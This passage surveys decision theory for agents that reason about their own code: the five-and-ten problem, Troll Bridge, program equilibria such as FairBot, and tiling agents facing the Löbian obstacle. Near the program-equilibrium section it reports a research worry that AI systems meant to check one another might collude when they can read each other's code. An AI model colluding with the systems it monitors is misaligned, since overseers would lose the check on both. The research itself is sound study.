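3. It takes the action with the highest payoff.

In the five-and-ten problem, PA proves from U's code alone that taking the $10 gives 10. Suppose PA also proved that taking the $10 gives 0. Together these imply that the agent won't take the $10, so PA would prove that too. The agent would then take the $10 by its first rule, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, no such proof exists, and the agent compares the true payoffs and takes the $10.

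Slepnev first wrote that a spurious proof would make the theory inconsistent, then changed this to "unsound" after a reader corrected him. For the action that the agent checks first, consistency is enough to rule out such a proof. If PA proved that the agent won't take that action, it could also prove that this proof exists and that the agent takes the action because of it, which is a contradiction. For an action that the agent checks later, PA would also have to prove that no earlier check had already determined the agent's action. It cannot do this without proving its own consistency, so the argument needs soundness here.

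The agent also needs more power than any computer has. To get past the first step, it must know that PA has no proof that it will avoid some action, and a search that finds no proof never ends. Slepnev therefore gives the agent a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any program halts, and so whether any sentence is provable. An agent with a limit on proof length would not need the oracle, but Slepnev objected that such a limit is an arbitrary number that one can't derive from the universe program.

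*Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012) describes a version that works within a time limit. The agent looks for proofs that an action gives *at least* some payoff, and takes the action with the highest guarantee it has found. Given enough time, it proves that taking the $10 gives at least 10, so the action it takes must have a proved guarantee of 10 or more. If PA is sound, that guarantee is true, and only taking the $10 satisfies it. A spurious proof that taking the $5 gives at least 1,000 would make the agent take the $5 and get 5. The proved statement would then be false, so if PA is sound, the agent can't find such a proof within the time limit.

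This agent behaves much as if it had a separate rule about acting against its proofs. If it could prove that it won't take some action, it could prove any payoff guarantee for that action, however high, and would favor it. Benson-Tilsen's agents can get the same effect by trying the highest possible payoff first for every action. He proves that this is the only search order that guarantees the best result for an agent that knows only its options and the possible payoffs.

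Benson-Tilsen still finds the rule unsatisfactory because the agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself and might delete the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule also has no straightforward version for probabilities, since an agent that takes any action to which it assigns probability 0 may instead assign some actions an infinitely small probability. Slepnev's agent gives up if PA proves no payoff for one of its actions, which often happens in games between players with different code or different payoffs.

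### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a decision problem in which agents of this kind reason strangely in a new way. Abram Demski presents it in *Troll Bridge* (2019) as a story. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. In the version for an agent that relies on PA, the payoffs are:

| What happens | Payoff |
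|---|---|
| The agent crosses and PA is consistent | +10 |
| The agent crosses and PA is inconsistent | −10 |
| The agent does not cross | 0 |

The agent goes through the possible payoffs from highest to lowest. For each one, it looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to that payoff, and it takes the first action for which it finds a proof. It first checks whether PA proves that crossing gives +10.

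Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10".

1. Suppose PA proves B, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing gives +10 or that it gives 0. Either of these, together with B, implies that the agent doesn't cross, so PA proves that it doesn't.
3. PA then also proves that crossing gives +10, because the "if" part is provably false.
4. This is the first thing the agent looks for, so PA can prove that the agent crosses.
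5. PA has now proved that the agent crosses and that it doesn't, so PA is inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10.
6. So if PA proves B, then B is true. PA can carry out this argument, and by Löb's theorem it proves B.

PA also proves that staying put gives 0. If PA is consistent, it proves nothing better about crossing, so the agent doesn't cross.

Demski's write-up applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses. A commenter objected that this isn't valid in general. The theorem requires PA to prove □B → B without extra assumptions. The proof here avoids the problem by applying the theorem only after dropping both suppositions.

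Demski thinks it's crazy for this agent to be certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He doesn't blame it for staying off the bridge, since it acts only on proofs and can't prove that PA is consistent.

In his version with probabilities, refusing to cross looks wrong. The agent assigns probability 1 to whatever is provable and 0 to whatever is refutable. If it assigns probability 0 to crossing, it crosses, and if it assigns probability 0 to staying, it stays. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and stays if the two are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the probability-0 rule.

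Suppose again that B is provable and that the agent crosses. If crossing had an expected payoff, it was −10, which is less than 0, so the agent can only have crossed because of the probability-0 rule. The troll therefore blows up the bridge. This shows that B is true if it is provable, so B again follows by Löb's theorem, and the agent does not cross.

The result hardly depends on the payoffs. If the agent lost only 0.000001 in an explosion and gained 10 from a safe crossing, it would still refuse to cross. With those payoffs, an agent that weighed the risks would cross unless it thought an explosion almost certain.

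Random exploration doesn't help, because the troll can count exploration as a dumb reason too. Demski argues that an exploring agent then proves, in much the same way, that crossing is bad. He also claims, without proving it, that an agent that learns to assign probabilities to unproved statements might cross safely for a long time, then find the proof that crossing is bad and stop.

### Whether refusing to cross is a mistake

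Several readers of *Troll Bridge* thought that the agent reasons correctly. As one of them explained it, if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its logic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the bridge will blow up and the agent had better not cross. Another reader added that an observer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, but he thought it was wrong for the agent to use this inference when deciding what to do.

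Demski illustrates his objection with chess. A player can force checkmate in four moves by moving her queen into danger. She reasons that only poor players put their queen in danger and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she should make a different move. After some discussion, he conceded that it can be sensible to expect bad play after a move that looks bad for independent reasons. The mistake is to expect bad play after a move that one considers bad only because one expects bad play to follow it. He accepts that an agent that acts only on proofs may have an independent reason to stay off the bridge, since it can't prove that crossing is safe. The agent that reasons with probabilities has no such reason, because it could take a calculated risk.

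People also dispute whether the problem is fair. A commenter noticed that the argument fails if the first agent crosses by default instead of staying. Demski replied that the troll can be changed to punish crossing by default too. A troll that could punish anything would prove little, so Demski says it should punish only what supporters of the decision theory in question would themselves call a bad reason. Some supporters of proof-based decision theory still reject the example because they see nothing wrong with an agent that treats the consistency of PA as depending on its choice. Demski considers this disagreement the crux for the proof-based agent.

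According to the later *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), the problem is that agents that reason logically refuse to cross no matter what they believed beforehand. A learning program that does no logical reasoning may also fail to cross if the troll punishes exploration and the program starts with low expectations of crossing. But if it starts out expecting crossing to go well, it crosses, gets 10 and keeps crossing.

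If the refusal is a mistake, the natural premise to give up is the rule that the agent acts against its own proofs, since every version of the argument uses some form of it. But without the rule, the agent is again vulnerable to spurious proofs, which Demski thinks are much more common than trolls. Another option is to limit the agent's thinking time so that it doesn't find the proof. Demski replies that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop before its other conclusions were reliable, and that nobody has a procedure for stopping in the right places.

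Demski prefers to drop the premise that an agent's expectations about its actions must agree with everything it can prove. An agent that has crossed many such bridges safely would expect +10 from crossing, even if PA proved that crossing gives −10. This expectation would still have to match experience whenever the agent did cross. He admits that letting an agent expect something its own logic rules out is a sacrifice, but thinks any solution has to include something similar. A critic worried that an agent willing to ignore a proof here might ignore good evidence elsewhere. Demski has the better case for the bridge, because the agent would in fact get across if PA is consistent. His proposal does not answer the harder question of how far an agent may disregard proofs in general.

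### Conditionals with impossible "if" parts

If A is a fixed program that returns 5, then "A returns 10" is as impossible as 2 + 2 = 5, because what a program returns is a fact of arithmetic. "What if A returned 10?" therefore calls for a counterlogical, a conditional whose "if" part is logically impossible. An agent that knows its own code needs counterlogicals to compare its options. Demski and Garrabrant note that this rules out most existing accounts of counterfactual reasoning, which assume that the "if" part is possible, as it is in "What if the sun went out?"

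Some researchers therefore look for a separate theory of counterlogicals. One idea was to use proof length, for example by dismissing a conditional if refuting its "if" part takes a shorter proof than proving the conditional. Eisenstat devised the mathematical form of Troll Bridge as a counterexample to a proposal of this kind by Scott Garrabrant. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes a universe that gives 10 if A returns 1 and PA is consistent, 0 if A returns 1 and PA is inconsistent, and 5 otherwise. A returns 1 if PA proves that doing so gives 10, and returns 2 if not.

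If A returns 1, PA has proved that returning 1 gives 10. PA also proves that A returns 1, so it proves that the payoff is 10 and hence that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, PA is then inconsistent, and the payoff is 0. This argument is a short proof in PA that returning 1 gives 0. But PA has no proof of any length that A won't return 1, because such a proof would yield a proof that returning 1 gives 10, A would return 1, and PA would be inconsistent. So "if A returned 1, the payoff would be 0" counts as a serious conditional under the test of proof length. The post argues that we should trust our intuition that it isn't one.

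Others doubt that there is a correct theory of counterfactuals to find. A commenter on *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow* argues that people construct counterfactuals for a purpose rather than finding them in the world. In this view, some ways of constructing them are better because agents that use those ways do better across a range of possible worlds. The commenter admits that this requires saying which possible worlds count. Demski and Garrabrant allow that counterfactuals may be inventions of the agent, but reply that this doesn't remove the mystery, because real agents manage to make decisions and we still can't write down what they do.

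A third approach treats the agent's choice as an input that can vary while the rest of the world stays fixed. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* suggests that the agent consider, for each action, a copy of itself altered to take that action in the present decision. The agent then works out how well each copy would do and takes the action of the most successful one. The copy that takes the $10 returns 10, so the "if" part is no longer impossible, the argument from Löb's theorem fails, and the agent takes the $10.

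A commenter there observed that this brings back the barrier between the agent and the world, and so treats Emmy like Alexei. This is harmless in the five-and-ten problem, because U runs A in one obvious place. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor also runs the agent's code. If Emmy imagines altering only the copy that picks up the boxes, the contents stay the same whatever she picks, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking one. She takes both and gets $1,000. If she imagines altering the predictor's copy too, she takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

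Someone who writes down a decision problem usually marks the places where the agent's choice enters, which Demski and Garrabrant consider most of the work. Emmy has to find those places herself, and the predictor's code may not look like hers. To recognise that both programs will give the same answer, she has to prove something about what her own returns.

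## Agents that read each other's source code

In Newcomb's problem the predictor runs Emmy's code but has no decision of its own to make. If Emmy meets another agent and each can read the other's code, she has to predict an agent that is trying to predict her. The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses these payoffs, with the row player's first:

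| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player one more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. If the two play only once and neither choice can affect the other, each does better by defecting. Each then gets 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of a choice. Each program receives the other's source code as input and then cooperates or defects. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different program.

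Two programs that always defect form a program equilibrium, but both players do better in some others. CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots get 3 each, and a player who switches to any other program gets at most 1. However, adding a comment to one CliqueBot's code makes both defect.

### Why mutual simulation never ends

A more tolerant program would base its move on what its opponent does rather than on how the opponent's code is written. For example, it could simulate the opponent playing against it and copy the opponent's move. This works against a program that always cooperates. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, and neither ever returns an answer.

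A time limit doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each program stops simulating after a million steps and then defects. The simulated opponent also needs a million steps of simulation before it answers, so each program runs out of time first and both defect. If they cooperated when they ran out of time, any program that defected slowly enough could exploit them.

### FairBot

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes agents that try to prove what their opponent will do instead of simulating it. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and defects otherwise. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, so it cannot be exploited.

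Slepnev first showed that two FairBots cooperate with each other. Each seems to need the other to cooperate first, so mutual defection might look just as possible. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates with the first".

1. From the code of the two FairBots, PA proves □B → A and □A → B.
2. If PA proves "A and B", it also proves A and B separately. So PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
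3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".
4. Each FairBot therefore has the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

The argument depends only on what the programs try to prove, so two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. The pair is also a program equilibrium, since a player who replaces one FairBot gets 3 if the new program cooperates with the other FairBot and at most 1 if it doesn't.

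### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, so it gets 3 when it could get 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault. They argue that many things in the world behave like CooperateBot without deserving anything in return. In their example, someone with a cold has no obligation to spread the virus to her friends just because it hasn't mutated into something worse.

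Their PrudentBot cooperates only if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA + Con(PA) proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects.

CooperateBot meets the condition about PrudentBot, but it also cooperates with DefectBot. So if PA + Con(PA) is sound, that theory doesn't prove that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore defects and gets 4, and CooperateBot gets 0.

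PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA cannot prove that there is no such proof, since it would then prove its own consistency, but PA + Con(PA) can. FairBot therefore passes PrudentBot's test involving DefectBot. Each program then cooperates if PA proves that the other does, so the argument for two FairBots applies again.

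PrudentBot needs the test against a third program. Suppose an agent looked only at what PA proves about its opponent's behaviour towards it. If PA proved that this agent cooperates with FairBot, PA would also prove that FairBot cooperates with the agent. The agent would then be unable to distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, so it would have to treat them alike.

No program does best against every opponent, because for any program X, someone can write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program.

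### Why these matches are decidable

FairBot and PrudentBot are what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent's action depends only on what is provable about how its opponent acts towards it and towards simpler modal agents. CliqueBot isn't a modal agent, because it can treat two programs with different source code differently even when they behave identically.

We can write a match between modal agents as equations in the provability logic GL, with every action on the right-hand side inside a □. This lets us work out the result stage by stage, as with Henkin's and Gödel's sentences. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot if and only if □⊥ is true. PrudentBot cooperates with CooperateBot if and only if □□⊥ is true, since PA + Con(PA) proves something false about CooperateBot only if PA proves □⊥.

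| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot cooperates with FairBot | true | true | true |
| FairBot cooperates with DefectBot | true | false | false |
| PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot | true | true | true |
| PrudentBot cooperates with CooperateBot | true | true | false |

If PA is sound, the final value is what the agent does. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports that a program based on this method can run tournaments between dozens of modal agents.

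This doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem, because the method starts from the agents' modal formulas and doesn't determine whether an arbitrary program behaves like FairBot.

### Programs with a limit on proof length

FairBot's search never ends if the proof it is looking for doesn't exist, so FairBot isn't an ordinary program. Critch's bounded version searches only for proofs with at most k symbols and defects if it finds none. Critch and colleagues call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and Duclaux and colleagues call it DupocBot.

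With k = 10, DupocBot defects even against CooperateBot, because no proof about CooperateBot is that short. But when k is large enough, the bounded form of Löb's theorem applies, and two DupocBots cooperate. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the two programs would do, around 95% predicted that they would defect. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) lists finding an explicit threshold for k as an open problem.

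CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects, which is the reverse of DupocBot's rule. For large k, two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it. If there is a short enough proof that they defect, they find it and defect, so by the bounded theorem such a proof exists.

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. They wanted to argue by symmetry, since swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other. But the swap might change which proofs are short enough to find.

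Duclaux and colleagues prove the conjecture for a proof system designed to remove this difficulty. Its language has one constant for each action, and its axioms specify only that one constant is 0 and the other is 1. Exchanging the constants turns any proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. DupocBot can't be the one that cooperates, because CupodBot would then exploit it. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates for every k.

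Duclaux and colleagues also construct a bounded PrudentBot, which Critch and colleagues had left as an open problem. It exploits CooperateBot when k is large, but nobody knows whether it cooperates with a copy of itself or with DupocBot. To cooperate, it would have to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. The opponent defects because its own proof search fails, so PrudentBot would have to prove that failure. Whether such a proof fits within k symbols is tied to the open question about short proofs of bounded consistency. Duclaux and colleagues study all 78 pairings of twelve programs in the Lean proof assistant and settle 69. The other nine depend on questions of this kind.

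### Self-fulfilling proofs that help and harm

Löb's theorem leads two FairBots to cooperate, but in the five-and-ten problem it leads an agent to take the smaller bill. Both effects occur in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Critch and colleagues define a program called DIMCID, which is meant to protect itself from exploitation. It defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. As an easy example, they state that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot.

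Duclaux and colleagues show that this is wrong. If k is large enough, DIMCID defects against every opponent:

1. Suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID defects.
2. The sentence "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" then has a false "if" part, so a few more lines prove it.
3. DIMCID finds this proof and defects.
4. So if there is a short proof that DIMCID defects, it does defect. By the bounded form of Löb's theorem, there is such a proof.

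The sentence that DIMCID proves gives no information about its opponent, just as the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem gives no information about the value of the $10 bill. The mistake happens to earn DIMCID 4 instead of 3 against CooperateBot, but it lowers its payoff against DupocBot. DupocBot can't prove that DIMCID cooperates, because that is false, so both defect and get 1.

Another of their programs, CIMCIC, cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Two CIMCICs cooperate when k is large, and neither can be exploited. When CIMCIC acts on its proof, it makes the "if" part true by cooperating, so its opponent must cooperate too if its theory is sound. DIMCID instead defects when it acts on its proof. This makes the "if" part false, so its opponent may do anything. The agent in the five-and-ten problem makes the same mistake as DIMCID, because it responds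 to a proof about taking the $10 by not taking it.

A self-fulfilling proof can also lead to a bad result without any conditional. Each of two CupodBots correctly proves that the other will defect, but both would have done better if neither had found the proof.

### Cooperation by simulation with a random stop

Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids endless simulation. It cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, each starts a chain of simulations that ends when a program cooperates immediately. If ε is 0.1, a chain involves ten programs on average. The last program cooperates and all the others copy it, so the two players always cooperate.

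If one player switches to DefectBot, the other program still cooperates with probability ε. The player who switched gets an average payoff of 4ε + (1 − ε), which is 1.3 when ε is 0.1. Switching helps that player only if ε is greater than 2/3. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) extends the method to games with more players and proves that such programs halt with probability 1 when they play each other.

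The table gives each program's average payoff against four opponents, with ε = 0.1 and no limit on proof length:

| Program | CooperateBot | DefectBot | A copy of itself | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Simulation with a random stop | 3 | 0.9 | 3 | 3 |

Oesterheld's program doesn't need to search for proofs, but with probability ε it stops at once and cooperates, which lets DefectBot exploit it. It also fails PrudentBot's test because it sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld changes the test so that an opponent passes if it provably defects against DefectBot with at least some chosen probability. If that probability is at most 1 − ε, PrudentBot and Oesterheld's program cooperate with each other.

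Simulation with a random stop also avoids the exponential amount of computation needed to search through all possible proofs. Critch and colleagues reply that a program can begin its search with the most promising proofs. If two DupocBots first check the proof that they cooperate, both stop almost immediately.

### Payor's lemma

James Payor found an argument for cooperation that uses proofs but needs less logic than Löb's theorem. His lemma says that if PA proves □(□P → P) → P, then PA proves P. The proof uses only D1 and D2 from the derivability conditions:

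1. P → (□P → P) is a tautology, so PA proves □P → □(□P → P).
2. Together with the assumption, this gives □P → P.
3. By D1, PA proves □(□P → P).
4. By the assumption again, PA proves P.

The proof needs neither a self-referential sentence like ψ nor D3, so the lemma also applies to reasoners who can believe something without believing that they believe it. However, its assumption is stronger than that of Löb's theorem, which requires only that PA prove □P → P.

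To use the lemma, we have to change FairBot. Let E be "both players cooperate", and let each player cooperate if PA proves □E → E, which says that if mutual cooperation is provable, then both players cooperate. From the players' code, PA proves □(□E → E) → E, so by Payor's lemma PA proves E, and both cooperate.

However, the usual argument that these players can't be exploited depends on Löb's theorem. By that theorem, PA proves □E → E only if it proves E, and then the opponent does cooperate. The argument can fail with a different kind of provability. For example, PA can prove that a sentence it refutes isn't provable in Rosser's sense. PA refutes E when the opponent is DefectBot, so if □ stands for Rosser's predicate, PA proves □E → E, and the player cooperates and gets 0.

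### What the players have to know

Two FairBots don't need to use the same theory to cooperate. According to Barasz and colleagues, they cooperate if both theories include a common part to which Löb's theorem applies, and this part can prove that both theories include it. A FairBot that uses PA + Con(PA) even cooperates with one that uses PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent".

But a FairBot with a false axiom is no longer safe. Suppose its opponent cooperates only if PA proves 0 = 1. The opponent defects, but this FairBot can prove that the opponent cooperates, so it cooperates and gets 0.

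All these results also assume that each player sees the code the other will actually run. Duclaux and colleagues weaken this assumption by giving each program only a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. If both players can always change what their programs do without changing the distribution the other program receives, the equilibria in which neither player randomises have the same outcomes as in the original game, so both players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

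They also simulated populations of eight kinds of program with different amounts of information. In one series, programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% confident that their opponent was one they would cooperate with if they knew its code. Mutual cooperation became possible when their information removed 48% of their uncertainty about their opponent. At 47%, both programs defected in every equilibrium. These figures depend on the choice of programs and on an assumption about the unsettled pairings, so they don't give a general threshold. Duclaux and colleagues worry that AI systems meant to check one another might collude in this way, in which case greater transparency between them could be harmful.

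Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions could cooperate in a similar way. Two companies could inspect each other's rules and staff, then sign a prediction that both will cooperate. If each company is disposed to cooperate once it knows that the other will, signing the prediction could make it true. This is an analogy, since a company doesn't act on the theorems of a formal theory. Barasz and colleagues caution that applying their own results to governments and corporations would not be straightforward.

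## Trusting a successor's reasoning

A FairBot only has to find out whether its opponent cooperates, but Emmy needs to know more about a program that she is about to build and put in charge of her work, because it will act on proofs she hasn't seen. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013), a draft paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), studies agents that approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves. Such agents form a repeating pattern, like tiles on a floor, so researchers say that a property "tiles" if an agent that has it is not motivated to change it in later versions of itself.

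### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent takes an action only if it has proved that the action serves its goal. Suppose Emmy is such an agent and controls a water tank that must never overflow. She takes an action only if her theory T proves that the tank will never overflow if she does. She is considering whether to hand control of the tank to a faster program S tomorrow. S follows the same rule with a theory T′. If S finds no suitable proof, it permanently closes the inlet valve, which T proves is safe.

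Handing over is itself an action, so Emmy needs a proof that it is safe:

1. From S's source code, T proves that S takes an action b only if b is closing the valve or T′ proves "if S does b, the tank never overflows".
2. Emmy doesn't know what S will do, so her proof has to cover every b.
3. For each b, she has to get from "T′ proves that the tank never overflows if S does b" to "the tank never overflows if S does b". This step is an instance of the reflection principle for T′.
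4. If T′ is the same theory as T, Löb's theorem applies. T proves the step for a particular b only if it already proves that the tank never overflows if S does b.
5. So Emmy needs a separate proof in advance for every action open to S, including opening the inlet and leaving it open. For an action that would flood the tank, she would have to prove that S won't take it.

She could do that by working out S's decision herself, but then she would hardly need S. This difficulty, the Löbian obstacle, differs from the familiar problem that some safe programs can't be proved safe. S follows the same rule as Emmy, and if T is sound, the rule is as safe when S uses it as when she does. Leaving her code unchanged doesn't avoid the problem, because her future self is also a successor that uses T.

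The obstacle depends on Emmy not knowing what S will do. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff insisted that a theory of trust should allow for such ignorance. They called this requirement the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, and researchers call reasoning that meets it Vingean reflection. Someone who asks a grandmaster to finish her chess game can expect to win without predicting the grandmaster's moves, because she can rely on the grandmaster's ability. Emmy would like to rely on S's rule in the same way.

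### Weaker theories

Emmy's proof works if T proves the reflection principle for T′. But T then proves that T′ is consistent, which T′ cannot prove about itself unless it is inconsistent. S therefore has to use a weaker theory than Emmy's, and S's own successor has to use one that is weaker still.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes the simplest arrangement of this kind, which comes from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. T₀ is ZFC, the standard set theory, and each Tₙ₊₁ is Tₙ plus the reflection principle for Tₙ. An agent that starts with T₇ can build one that uses T₆, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent is using T₀ and can't justify another rewrite by this argument.

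Fallenstein also found an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each theory proves that the next proves no false sentences of the form "for every number ℓ, such-and-such holds", where a program can check each case. One such sentence is "for every number ℓ, the tank does not overflow in minute ℓ", if a program can simulate the tank. Because the sequence never ends, an agent can rewrite itself any number of times.

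The class also includes less obvious statements, such as that one plan earns at least as much in total as another when later rewards count for less and less. An agent can show this by proving that, after any number of steps, the first plan's rewards so far plus the most it could still earn are at least the second plan's rewards so far. Each such comparison is a finite calculation. But an agent with these theories cannot, in general, rely on its successor's proof that something will happen at some unspecified time.

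### A theory with an unknown number

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's parametric construction lets the successor keep exactly the same theory. Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, credits this idea of "parametric polymorphism" to Fallenstein. In a simple version, we add to Peano arithmetic (PA) a symbol κ that names an unspecified natural number. For every formula φ, we also add the axiom "if κ > 0 and this theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1)". We call the resulting theory T_κ.

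Emmy now takes an action only if T_κ proves that it keeps the tank from overflowing for the next κ days, starting today. S will follow the same rule from tomorrow. Emmy can then prove that handing over is safe:

1. Unless S closes the valve, it takes an action only if T_κ proves that the action is safe for κ days.
2. If κ > 0, the new axiom implies that the action really is safe for κ − 1 days.
3. Emmy checks that the tank won't overflow today. Together with the κ − 1 days from tomorrow, that makes κ days.
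4. If κ = 0, there are no days to check.

S can use the same proof to justify its own successor, and so can every later program. The guarantee is also true if PA is sound. When κ = 0, the new axioms have no effect. If all of T_κ's axioms are true when κ = n, then so are its theorems, so the axioms are also true when κ = n + 1. By induction, T_κ's theorems are true for every value of κ, so the tank never overflows.

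Gödel's second incompleteness theorem doesn't rule this out, because T_κ proves that it is consistent if κ > 0 but cannot prove that κ > 0. However, Emmy proves safety only for κ days. She cannot conclude within T_κ that the tank will never overflow, although we can. A commenter on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* explains that κ does not limit the length of the chain of successors, because such an agent never discovers anything about κ and can always build another like itself.

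### The procrastination paradox

We could instead use the diagonal lemma to add to T an axiom that everything the extended theory proves is true, but by Löb's theorem the extended theory is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares show with an example that this problem is more than a technicality.

Their agent has a fallback action and a component, called the suggester, that searches for a better action. The agent doesn't trust the suggester, so it accepts a suggestion only with a proof that the suggested action is at least as good as the fallback. The fallback could be to do nothing, which is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that agents that improve on a fallback in this way can approve similar successors in environments with a suitable causal structure.

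Now suppose the agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. Its fallback is to press the button at once. The suggester proposes waiting, which leaves the agent with the same code and the same choice tomorrow. The agent reasons as follows:

1. Tomorrow I will either press the button or have a proof that waiting is as good as pressing it.
2. My theory proves only true things, so in the second case waiting really will be as good.
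3. In both cases, someone will press the button eventually.
4. So waiting today is as good as pressing the button today.

The agent waits, and because it reasons the same way every day afterwards, it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An inconsistent theory can prove any falsehood, but the false conclusion that the button will be pressed follows from a short, natural argument that uses little more than the agent's trust in its later self.

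An agent that uses ZFC can't infer from "I will have a proof" that waiting really will be as good, so it falls back to pressing the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as how the paradox is resolved in ZFC, and warn that any remedy for the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

The parametric construction passes this test if the goal is that someone presses the button within κ days. T_κ's theorems also hold for κ = 0, where the deadline is today, so T_κ can prove that an action meets this goal only if the action gets the button pressed today. Fallenstein's infinite sequence also does not justify waiting, because "someone will press the button at some time" is not a claim about every number.

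### Proving that a proof will exist

Payor's post addresses a puzzle by Slepnev. We can ask a program whether it would like chocolate, or show it the source code of another program and ask whether it accepts that program as its successor. We want a program that accepts the chocolate, accepts many successors, and never starts a chain of successors in which some program refuses the chocolate.

A program that accepts no successors meets the safety requirement but is useless. A program that accepts only exact copies of itself also meets the requirement, but it is as fragile as CliqueBot. Payor begins with a more flexible program, Bot. A program X is *good* if, in every finite chain that starts with X and in which each program accepts the next as its successor, every program accepts the chocolate. Bot accepts the chocolate, and it accepts Y as its successor if T proves that Y is good.

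If T is sound, Bot is good, but Bot doesn't accept itself. To prove that Bot is good, T would have to prove that every program T can prove good is good. T proves that a program that refuses chocolate isn't good, so T would also have to prove that T can't prove that program good. Since an inconsistent theory proves everything, T would then prove its own consistency.

Payor changes the definition so that a program X is *new-good* if it accepts the chocolate and, for every program Y that X accepts, T proves that Y is new-good. The definition refers to itself, but only inside "T proves that", so the diagonal lemma supplies a suitable formula. NewBot accepts the chocolate, and accepts a program Y exactly when T proves that Y is new-good. NewBot therefore meets both conditions for being new-good. T proves this, so NewBot accepts itself.

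NewBot also accepts the original Bot. If T is sound, every new-good program is good, because we can follow any chain from one program to the next and find that each accepts the chocolate. The definition of "new-good" refers to itself, and by Löb's theorem all its solutions are provably equivalent. One reader had objected that self-referential definitions can have many solutions, so programs using different ones might not trust each other, but he withdrew the objection when he saw the equivalence.

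But NewBot trusts T no more than Bot did. It checks that a proof will exist for each later successor, but not that the proved statement is true. For example, it rejects a program that accepts Y whenever T proves that T proves that Y is new-good, because T can't remove the extra "T proves that". Payor calls the method brittle and notes that someone else proposed the idea thirteen years earlier.

The method also works less well for goals that a program can leave to its successor. Suppose we apply it to the button and call a program new-good if it presses the button or if T proves that its successor is new-good. A program that never presses the button and always keeps itself as its successor is then new-good if and only if T proves that it is new-good. The statement that it is new-good is therefore Henkin's sentence, which T proves by Löb's theorem, so a program that relied on this definition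 would accept a successor that never presses the button. This cannot happen with the chocolate, because every program in the chain has to do its part immediately.

### Trust with probabilities

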